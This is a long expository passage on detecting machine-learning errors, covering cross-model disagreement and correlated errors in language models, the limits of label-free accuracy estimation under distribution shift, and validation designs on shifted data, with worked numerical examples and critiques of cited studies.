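Researchers train the weights *w* and the constant *b* on answers they have already marked right or wrong. These marks supply outside information, so a probe can learn to detect some errors that sampling misses.

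In *HACK*, which again used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a probe trained specifically on confident hallucinations was only 1% to 5% better at preventing them than general-purpose methods. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which developers of commercial models rarely give to users, and it learns any systematic mistake in its labels. It may work best where the activations contain some trace of the right answer. If the model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact, the probe may have nothing to detect.

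### Asking a second model

A second model can either answer the question itself or evaluate the first model's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, do the latter with a measure they call cross-model perplexity. They feed the question and the first model's answer into the second model, the verifier, and record the probability that it assigns to each token of the answer. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *p_T*,

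CMP = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *pₜ*)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the verifier gives to the answer's tokens. If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. A high perplexity means that the verifier would have been unlikely to write that answer. The method takes little compute because the verifier doesn't have to write anything.

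Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of models ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities. In one of the best pairs, made up of two 7-billion-parameter models, the first model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90.

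The advantage was less clear on other tasks. The next table gives mean AUROCs for pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, with or without a text that contains the answer, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
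| Whether the two models' answers differ | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy beat cross-model perplexity on every task except MMLU, but it required ten sampled answers per question. Comparing the first model's answer with a second model's beat cross-model perplexity on all four tasks. Its high value of 0.90 on GSM8K is probably due largely to strong second models. One solved 90% of the problems, while some of the models it checked solved only 24% or 37%, so comparing answers was close to checking them against an answer key.

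Gorbett and Jana also show that a verifier can miss errors when it has the same gaps as the first model. On MMLU, they used Llama 3 8B to verify answers from OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. The verifier's average perplexity was about nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in all other cases, but it did not jump this way when both models were wrong. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on TriviaQA, the verifier's AUROC fell to 0.42, which is below chance, while the first model's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85.

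Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine repeated answers with other models. A program first rates the similarity in meaning of pairs of answers. Let *A* be the average similarity between the tested model's own answers, and *B* the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Then

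- variation within the model = 1 − *A*
- disagreement with other models = *A* − *B*
- total = 1 − *B*

If a model answers "Sydney" every time, then *A* = 1 and the first quantity is zero. If the other models answer "Canberra", and the program rates the two answers' similarity at 0.4, the second quantity is 0.6. If the other models answer "Sydney" too, all three quantities are zero. (The paper calls the first quantity aleatoric uncertainty, although a model's answers can vary even when the outcome itself involves no randomness.)

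Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, disagreement with other models was still significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On each task, the total of self-disagreement and disagreement between models also ranked errors better on average than self-agreement alone. Both methods used ten answers, either two from each of five models or all ten from one. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using the total instead of self-agreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models have since been replaced by stronger ones. Another language model judged which answers were right, so the results depend partly on that model's accuracy.

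The method worked best when each question had one right answer that the models expressed in similar words. It worked poorly for summaries because two very different summaries of the same article can both be good.

### Errors that models share

All of these methods miss an error that the second model makes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. For another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

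Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models can choose the same one without sharing a flaw in their training. An incorrect answer key also makes two matching correct answers count as a shared error. But when both models choose the same wrong option, comparing them won't expose the error, whether the cause is the option's plausibility or a shared training flaw.

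Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. When models were used to judge other models' answers, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

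The correlation also appears in newer models. Ding found 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and on 10 of them they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model picked each letter, they would match by chance on 38%, or about 5 questions. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 10 out of 15. For Opus 4.7 it was 6 out of 12, which was not statistically significant.

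A larger panel of models can still agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, but that alone does not explain its poor result. The models' average accuracy was 75%, so if their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Instead, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

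Manrique and colleagues add that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they conclude that the models collectively know the answers. That conclusion is too strong, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions. The finding that voting did not help is better supported.

Correlated errors are harder to interpret when models give probabilities. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

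But much of that correlation arises because the same outcome enters every model's error. If two people who know nothing chose their forecasts independently, their errors would still be correlated. With half of the outcomes being yes, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. If each person's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance of 0.04, the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not by itself show that models have the same flaws. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so the mean of their forecasts was 11 points too high.

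### What agreement and disagreement prove

Suppose two models answer the same questions, and each question has exactly one right answer. Whenever the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Let *a* and *b* be their error rates, *d* the fraction of questions on which they disagree, *s* the fraction on which both give the same wrong answer, and *t* the fraction on which they give different wrong answers. The sum *a* + *b* counts a question once if one model is wrong and twice if both are. Since *d* already counts each question in *t* once and leaves out those in *s*,

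*a* + *b* = *d* + *t* + 2*s*

Neither *t* nor *s* can be negative, so *a* + *b* is at least *d*. If two models disagree on 12% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one model is wrong on 6% or more. This holds without labels or assumptions about how the models work, as long as each question has a single right answer and the comparison counts differently worded versions of the same answer as agreement.

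Agreement gives no such guarantee. If two models always agree, then *d* and *t* are zero and both models' error rates equal *s*, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and each wrong answer is a random pick from the three wrong options, both models are right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose the same wrong option on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). They therefore agree on 65.3% of questions, and about 2% of the agreed answers (1.3/65.3) are wrong. If instead both give the same wrong answer on 15% of questions and each is wrong alone on another 5%, they agree on 90% of questions, and about 17% of the agreed answers (15/90) are wrong.

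| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models agree | 65% | 90% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 17% |
| First model's errors that disagreement flags | 93% | 25% |
| First model's right answers that disagreement flags | 20% | 6% |
| AUROC of disagreement as a signal | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The models with shared errors agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Nobody can tell from the answers alone that the errors are shared. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions, and never on the same ones, also agree on 90% of questions, but all of their agreed answers are right. Methods that use agreement to estimate a model's accuracy on a whole dataset therefore have to assume something about *s* or measure it on labelled questions.

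### What makes a second model informative

The AUROC in the last row of the table depends on just two numbers. One is the detection rate, the share of the first model's errors on which the second model gives a different answer. The other is the false alarm rate, the share of the first model's right answers on which the second model differs. For a signal that is either on or off,

AUROC = ½ (1 + detection rate − false alarm rate)

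If the second model picks one of four options at random, it disagrees with 75% of the first model's wrong answers and 75% of its right ones, so disagreement detects errors with an AUROC of 0.5. To be useful, a second model has to be right often enough to keep false alarms low, and it has to make its errors on different questions from the first model.

These two requirements can conflict, since more accurate models shared more errors in the study by Kim and colleagues. How much skill the second model needs also varies with the task. Gorbett and Jana found that the accuracy gap between the two models had no clear effect on detection on MMLU, where some of the best results came from models of equal size from different developers. On TriviaQA, detection was better when the verifier had a larger accuracy advantage, perhaps because a model that has never encountered a fact cannot easily recognise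 a wrong answer about it.

Choosing a second model from another company is a sensible start, but it does not guarantee different errors. When Manrique and colleagues grouped their 15 models by how often they gave the same answers, models tended to group by accuracy more than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide in the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a compression program to compare the texts. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

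(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

If two texts take up 100 bytes each when compressed separately and 150 bytes when compressed together, the distance is 0.5. Texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is smaller. The distance also depends on how often each character occurs, so Tieman and Markou scrambled the characters, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the scrambled texts.

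They then tested the same models on ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this for each model's error rate and for how likely the other models were to choose those wrong answers. Pairs whose writing had a larger adjusted distance shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and for differences in meaning between their responses. The average rank correlation was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. Differences in meaning had no clear relation to shared errors once they accounted for accuracy. A second model may therefore make the same mistakes even if it phrases things differently or expresses different opinions.

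A correlation of −0.22 is too weak to reliably predict how much any particular pair's errors will overlap. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the smallest distance to 0.086 in the fifth with the largest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Even very different models shared more errors than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models makes a panel more accurate.

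The most direct method is to give both models labelled questions from the intended use and measure the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats. With 100 errors, this share is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. If the first model is wrong 20% of the time, finding 100 errors takes about 500 labelled questions.

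## What can be detected without any reference labels?

Labels often arrive late. A bank may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. Until then it has old labelled data, new unlabelled inputs and the model's outputs. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "performance prediction" for estimating accuracy from these data. Performance prediction can work well, but only under an assumption about how inputs and labels are related, and the unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption.

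### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model decides whether X-rays show pneumonia, and in world A it is right on 95% of them. World B contains the same X-rays, and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. But in world B a second disease causes some of the shadows, so the true label differs on 20% of the X-rays, all of which the model classified correctly in world A. Its accuracy in world B is therefore 75%.

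Any statistic *T* calculated from the inputs and the model's outputs, such as the average confidence or the spread of an ensemble, has the same distribution in both worlds. If a test based on *T* gives a false alarm 5% of the time in world A, it also gives an alarm 5% of the time in world B, which is no better than raising alarms at random. *T* doesn't help estimate the accuracy either. The safest guess is 85%, which is wrong by 10 points in either world, and more unlabelled X-rays would not improve it.

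The argument also applies to a second model, because its answers are the same in both worlds too. If it disagrees with the first model about the shadows, the disagreement is evidence only if there is a reason to trust the second model, such as knowing that it learned from better labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes using a large pre-trained model as the second model, on the grounds that existing estimators take all their evidence from the model under test.

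The change from world A to world B is a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. For models that rank stocks, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that no way of combining per-prediction error scores detects such a shift better than chance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a detector for models that predict from tables of data. On nine of ten datasets, a full-strength concept shift reduced accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, while the detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift.

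In a similar experiment, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) flipped up to 25% of the repayment labels in a dataset of 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club and left everything else unchanged. Four monitors, which tracked the loan features and the model's scores, entropy and confidence, gave exactly the same readings as before. This was guaranteed because none of them uses the labels, so the result confirms that the software works as intended but adds no evidence for the theory.

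The same ambiguity affects detectors of unusual inputs. Suppose 10% of inputs are outliers that look exactly like the most extreme 5% of normal inputs. The extreme range then contains 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14.5% of all inputs. The same data could also arise without any outliers if the normal inputs had drifted. In that case, a detector that may flag at most 5% of normal inputs can flag only 5/14.5, or 34%, of the extreme range. Without labels, the detector can't distinguish the two cases, so it can catch only 34% of the outliers in the first case. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves this limit in general. With a share *π* of outliers and a permitted false alarm rate *α*, no label-free detector can guarantee to catch more than *α*/(*π* + *α*(1 − *π*)) of the outliers that a detector with labels would catch.

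### Coverage for every class

Conformal prediction can return a set of possible labels that contains the true one in, for example, 90% of cases on average. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that old labels and new unlabelled inputs are not enough to guarantee 90% for each class separately after conditions change, unless one makes an assumption about the shift or accepts needlessly large sets.

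Suppose a system lists possible activities for each video and includes "fall" whenever a mismatch score is below a threshold. In daylight, 90% of real falls score below 0.3. In dim videos, the score for "fall" is always above 0.6, whatever the video shows. If no falls happen in dim light, a threshold of 0.3 includes the correct label for 90% of falls. If half of all falls happen in dim light, the same threshold does so for only 45%. The unlabelled videos can be identical in both cases. A rule that guarantees 90% coverage of falls in both cases must often include "fall" for dim videos, which in the first case only makes the lists longer. A rule that always lists every label would also meet the guarantee, but it would be useless.

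To check the construction, Han and colleagues ran label-free rules on 180 pairs of such worlds and got identical outputs within every pair. They also tested separate thresholds for each class under real shifts, setting them from old labels to aim for 90% coverage. On artificially degraded photographs, this raised coverage of the worst class from 39% to 67%. When they moved a model from one collection of human movement recordings to another, coverage was about 50% overall and close to zero for the worst class, with or without separate thresholds. The old thresholds did not show in advance which result to expect.

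### Tests for changed inputs

Shifts that change the inputs are detectable in principle. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides a feature's range into bins and compares the old share *qᵢ* of inputs in each bin with the new share *pᵢ*:

PSI = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

If 50% of last year's loan applicants earned more than $50,000 and 75% of this year's do, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.27 when incomes are split into two bins at $50,000. A common industry rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift.

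A change in the inputs does not necessarily make the model worse, however. With enough data, a significance test will also detect changes too small to matter. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about 6 percentage points. With a million of each, about 0.2 points is enough.

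Solozobov's loans also show how often the alarms go off from natural drift alone. He trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and monitored it until 2018 without retraining. The features' PSI was above 0.5, twice his alarm threshold, in every later year, and from 2012 all four monitors were above their thresholds. He then added artificial noise to three features, which raised the features' PSI by as much as 1.84 in some years but only from 1.89 to 1.94 in 2013. Solozobov concludes that the raw measurements distinguish added damage from natural drift. That is true when one can compare the same year with and without the noise, but a bank has only one version of each year's data.

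Alarms can be a poor guide to whether a shift harms accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, the detector flagged changes in how common each class was wherever they moved the inputs substantially, even though these changes barely affected accuracy, and it missed the concept shifts, which destroyed accuracy.

### From changed inputs to accuracy

Estimating accuracy from a change in the inputs requires an assumption about what stayed the same. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and 90% of them cough, compared with 30% of the other patients. A model diagnoses the disease in everyone who coughs, so it is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of patients who cough falls from 60% to 36%.

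Perhaps the disease has become rarer, while symptoms are as common as before among both sick and healthy people (label shift). The share of sick patients must then have fallen to 10%, because 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%, the share who now cough, and the model's accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. Or perhaps the clinic sees fewer people who cough, but 75% of coughing patients and 12.5% of the others are sick, as before (covariate shift). The accuracy is then 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%. The same data are therefore compatible with accuracy falling by 8 points or rising by 3.

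*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, unless we restrict which classifiers are possible, we can determine accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and our assumptions about the shift together leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. Any method that always works for covariate shift must therefore fail for some label shifts, and vice versa.

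### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator called average thresholded confidence. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled validation data and measure its error rate.
2. Calculate a confidence score for each validation case, such as the highest probability the model gives to any class.
3. Choose the threshold that leaves a share of validation cases equal to the error rate below it.
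4. Run the model on the new, unlabelled cases. The share of scores above the threshold is the estimated accuracy.

If a model is 90% accurate on 1,000 validation cases, the method sets a threshold just above the 100th lowest confidence score, so that the share of cases below it equals the error rate. If 25% of new cases fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. The scores also do not have to be calibrated probabilities, because the method only needs the share below the threshold to keep matching the error rate when conditions change.

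Suppose the model detects pneumonia only from a hospital's marker on the X-ray, which matched the diagnosis in 90% of validation cases. At a new hospital, the marker appears on the X-rays of healthy patients instead and matches the diagnosis only 10% of the time. If the model is as confident as before, 10% of cases still fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy remains 90% although the true accuracy is 10%.

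The accuracy estimate can be better if the model also uses real signs of disease. Suppose the marker and the real signs conflict in 20% of validation cases, and the model is wrong on half of those and right on everything else. Its accuracy is again 90%. If conflicting evidence lowers its confidence, half of the conflicting cases fall below the threshold. If conflicts then rise to 50% of cases, 25% of all cases fall below the threshold and the model is wrong on 25%, so the estimate of 75% accuracy is correct.

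Garg and colleagues analyze a simple classifier with one reliable feature and one shortcut. They prove that the accuracy estimate stays correct however often the shortcut misleads, as long as the classifier gives the reliable feature some positive weight and that feature's distribution within each class does not change. If the reliable feature becomes less pronounced in the new data, the method overestimates the accuracy.

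They tested the method on many image and text datasets. The next table compares some of its average errors, in percentage points, with those from using the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. The last four rows come from a benchmark in which the new images show either the same subtypes of each category as in training or unfamiliar ones. For example, a model might learn "bear" from some species and then be tested on others.

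| New data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 17 living categories, same subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 17 living categories, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 non-living categories, same subtypes | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| 26 non-living categories, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

Thresholding helped in every case in this table, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large to rely on the estimate when deciding whether a model is safe to use. New subtypes are also a common problem in practice.

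A more recent benchmark, *ODP-Bench* (2025), found that current estimators fail when the category is strongly but spuriously correlated with another attribute and the mix of subgroups changes. To check whether the correlation was responsible, it tested five estimators on one category at a time, which made such a correlation impossible. The rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy then averaged between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the category. Consistent with the marker example, these estimators are least reliable for models that have learned shortcuts.

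### Agreement-on-the-line

If one has several neural networks for the same task, the change in how often they agree can indicate the change in their accuracy. Earlier research had found that networks' accuracies on old and new data often lie close to a straight line after a suitable transformation. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that the rates at which pairs of networks agree then lie close to nearly the same line. The line has the form

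Φ⁻¹(new) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(old) + *b*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0 and 100%. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so one can fit *a* and *b* to the agreement rates and then apply the same formula to each network's old accuracy.

For example, one benchmark Baek and colleagues used consists of small photographs with artificial fog. The agreement rates gave *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239, which predicts 81% accuracy in fog for a network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs. The line through the true accuracies, with *a* = 0.834 and *b* = −0.228, gives 80%.

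A refined version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts where agreement was close to linear, and 3.9 points on the eighth. Its errors were larger on two datasets where the linear relation was weak. On images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, the average error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for thresholded confidence. On wildlife camera photographs, it was 5.0 points, compared with 12.1 for thresholded confidence and 4.5 for average confidence.

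The method's main advantage is that one can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line, and distrust the estimate if they do not. It also doesn't require training many networks from scratch, because versions saved during a single training run worked almost as well. But the lines matched only for neural networks; for random forests and linear models, the agreement rates followed a different line from the accuracies.

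The built-in check does not protect against the two-worlds problem. If the labels change and the inputs do not, every pair of networks agrees exactly as often as before. The agreement rates then lie on the line with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the method passes the check and predicts that accuracy is unchanged. Baek and colleagues observed the link between agreement and accuracy across many datasets, but they do not claim that it is universal.

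### Checking a model against its own measurements

Scientific models provide another kind of evidence because they predict the measurements used to fit them. A posterior predictive check simulates many datasets from a fitted Bayesian model and tests whether the real dataset looks typical of them.

Suppose 100 coin tosses produce 50 heads followed by 50 tails, and a model assumes that the tosses are independent with an unknown probability of heads. The fitted probability is close to 50%. The model passes a check on the number of heads, since its probability was fitted to that number. But sequences simulated from the model switch between heads and tails about 50 times, give or take 5, and the real one switches once. Comparing simulated and real sequences exposes the wrong assumption only if the statistic compared depends on the order of the tosses.

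Residuals, the differences between measurements and fitted values, can reveal errors. Fitting a straight line to a curve leaves residuals with long runs of the same sign, a pattern that pure noise would not show.

A third check tests whether the data conflict with the prior. Suppose an engineer expects a temperature of 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and a thermometer with the same standard deviation reads 20. The posterior mean is 15 degrees with a standard deviation of only 0.7, even though the prior mean and the reading are each 5 degrees away from it. Before the measurement, the model predicted a reading of 10 degrees with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4. The actual reading is about 7 standard deviations from that prediction, so comparing the two detects the conflict.

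All three checks can detect an error only if it affects the measurements in a way the model does not already explain, so the scale that reads 2 grams too high passes all three.

### Errors that an instrument does not measure

Computed tomography (CT) reconstructs a slice through an object from X-rays sent through it at many angles. When some rays are missing, a reconstruction program can fill the gap with a learned prior, an assumption about what such objects look like, drawn from example images. Gianni (2026) studied when filling the gap this way goes wrong without any warning, in *Predicting silent failures of learned inference under restricted access*.

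A program estimated *q*, the average density inside a small disc, with a 95% interval. A detector combined up to nine checks that don't require the true image, such as the size of the residuals and how typical the reconstruction looked. Gianni defines a silent failure as one where the detector raises no alarm and the true *q* lies outside the interval.

Let *x* be the object, *A* the operation that turns it into measurements, and *e* random noise, so that the measurements are

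*y* = *Ax* + *e*

If the object has a flaw *d*, the measurements become *Ax* + *Ad* + *e*. When *Ad* = 0, the data are the same as they would be without the flaw, so the estimate, the interval and every check are also the same, apart from any randomness within the program. Two different objects can therefore produce the same data even when nobody has changed any labels. For example, an instrument that measures only the sum of two densities cannot distinguish 3 and 5 from 6 and 2.

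Gianni shows that for a correctly specified model in which everything is linear and normally distributed, the average risk of a silent failure is exactly the probability of no alarm times the probability that the interval misses the truth. Suppose the detector has a 5% false alarm rate, and an invisible flaw shifts *q* by three times the standard deviation that the program reports. The interval misses the truth 85% of the time, and the detector raises no alarm 95% of the time, so the risk is 81%. This formula does not hold for learned systems in general, but Gianni used an approximation of it to calculate a risk score for each possible flaw.

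Gianni simulated measurements from real CT images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. He removed every ray that passed through the disc, so nothing inside it affected the data. He tested two reconstruction programs that shared one learned prior. On ordinary images, the programs' 95% intervals for the disc contained the truth only about 70% of the time, so he first widened them by factors of 2.1 and 2.3.

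He then specified 240 flaws, a quarter of them centred in the disc. Most were small bright spots or voids, and 48 were pieces of unfamiliar images of things such as figs, nuts and titanium screws. Before running any trials, he calculated all the risk scores and recorded a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would reveal any later change. He also decided in advance that success would require a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the scores and the observed rates of silent failure.

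Each flaw had ten trials, using five images with two noise draws each. The correlations were 0.79 for the first program, which uses a Laplace approximation, and 0.84 for the second, which uses an ensemble. Bright spots inside the disc never set off the detector. With the first program, the faintest spots caused silent failures in 35% of trials, the medium ones in 71% and the brightest in 87%.

The predictions therefore passed, but much simpler ones would have passed too. Gianni compared these rank correlations after the trials:

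| Predictor | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score fixed in advance | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Score from the physics, without the learned prior's structure | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Size of the flaw's effect on *q* | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Whether the flaw is in the hidden disc | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Knowing only which rays were missing would have been enough to meet the criterion, so Gianni claims that silent failures were predictable in this setting, but not that predicting them required the learned prior. The average risk score differed from the observed failure rate by up to 13 points across his experiments, so the score is not a probability.

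The exact correlations may not be reliable. The five images had a silent failure rate of 20% even without added flaws, and the correlations fell to 0.60 and 0.70 in a repeat with 20 images. All the objects came from one dataset, and the training and test data included slices from the same sample tubes. Gianni also chose where to put the flaws, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often a working scanner would miss a real defect.

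In a further experiment, he kept all the rays but made them noisier the more material they crossed. Silent failures became most common near the centre of the object and rarer further out, instead of stopping at a sharp edge. The programs' original intervals contained the truth 92% to 98% of the time on ordinary images. Even weak measurements of a region kept the reported uncertainty roughly accurate on average. Widening the intervals on ordinary images cannot ensure this for unusual flaws in a region with no measurements.

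## What does validation on shifted data reveal?

A developer who has labels for new cases can measure accuracy instead of estimating it from unlabelled inputs. The source of those cases determines what the measurement can reveal. A random split divides one collection into training and test sets, so anything peculiar to that collection, such as a hospital's marker, ends up in both.

A model can even score higher on a random split because of its fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they considered cancerous, perhaps using information that the photographs do not show. The best possible predictor on held-out photographs from the same clinics therefore has to use the ink. But if a clinic runs the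 model before a doctor has judged the lesion, the photograph contains no ink.

### A test only works if the shift breaks the shortcut

Suppose half of the X-rays in a collection show pneumonia, and a classifier predicts pneumonia whenever it detects a site marker, regardless of how the lungs look. The marker matches the diagnosis in 90% of the X-rays, so the classifier is 90% accurate on a random split. It is also 90% accurate at a second hospital with the same marking practice, so its developer can report a successful external validation. At a third hospital, where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis, its accuracy is 50%.

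The accuracy of such a classifier is the share of cases in which marker and diagnosis match. If they match in 85% of cases at the new hospital, accuracy falls by only 5 points, and a drop that small could easily be due to chance in a test of 100 cases.

Overall accuracy can also stay high after a shortcut stops working. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, 10% of X-rays carry the marker, and the two are unrelated, the classifier is right on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of cases. Yet it detects only 10% of the pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of the healthy patients, so its AUROC is 0.5. Reporting results separately for sick and healthy patients would expose the problem.

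Developers who suspect a particular shortcut can check before testing whether the new data will expose it, by counting how often the marker and the label match in that data. If they don't have a particular shortcut in mind, it makes sense to test at a site that differs from the training sites in as many ways as possible, such as scanners, staff and paperwork.

### Ways to shift a test

The common designs differ in what they change, and so in which errors they can expose.

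| Test data | Errors it can expose | Errors that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Later time period | Relations that have since changed; features that predicted the label only for a while | A marker that the site still uses |
| Unseen site | Site markers; gaps in the training population | Habits that all the sites share |
| Each known group left out in turn | Dependence on one group's peculiarities | Shortcuts common to every group |
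| New collection made by the old procedure | Adaptation to the old test set | Biases of the procedure itself |
| Inputs with one feature edited | Reliance on that feature | Reliance on features nobody thought to edit |

If the new labels contain the same mistakes as the old ones, all five designs will miss those mistakes.

To validate on **later periods**, the developer trains on cases from before a cut-off date and tests on cases from after it. Every step that learns from data, including the rule for filling in missing values, must use only the earlier cases. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used a satellite dataset with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the model's accuracy in the region where it does worst.

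**Unseen sites.** Two databases can come from the same hospital, so validating a model on a second database does not always test it at a new site. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, developed a model on 1,226 patients with sepsis and heart damage from the MIMIC-IV database. On 962 patients from MIMIC-III, its AUROC was 0.819, about the same as in cross-validation on the development data. But both databases hold records from the same American hospital, and there was hardly any shift between them, as measured by the population stability index. On 280 patients from the researchers' own hospital in Nanjing, where the shift was large, the AUROC was 0.758.

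That drop is about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be partly or wholly due to chance. The Nanjing hospital also used a different blood test for heart damage, and the researchers there excluded other causes by reading patients' records instead of relying on diagnosis codes. The definition of an eligible patient therefore changed along with the hospital.

Developers can test for systematic errors by leaving out one group at a time. With data from five hospitals, they train five models, each on four hospitals, and test each model on the fifth. The pattern of results can help locate a fault. Suppose hospital A supplies most of the pneumonia cases and is the only one that prints a marker on its X-rays. The four models trained on A's X-rays learn to treat a missing marker as a sign of health, so they miss pneumonia at the hospitals left out of their training. The model trained without A cannot learn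 to rely on the marker, so it may do well at A. Poor results everywhere except at A therefore suggest that A's data are the problem. However, the model that goes into use is usually trained on all five hospitals, so it is not one of the five tested.

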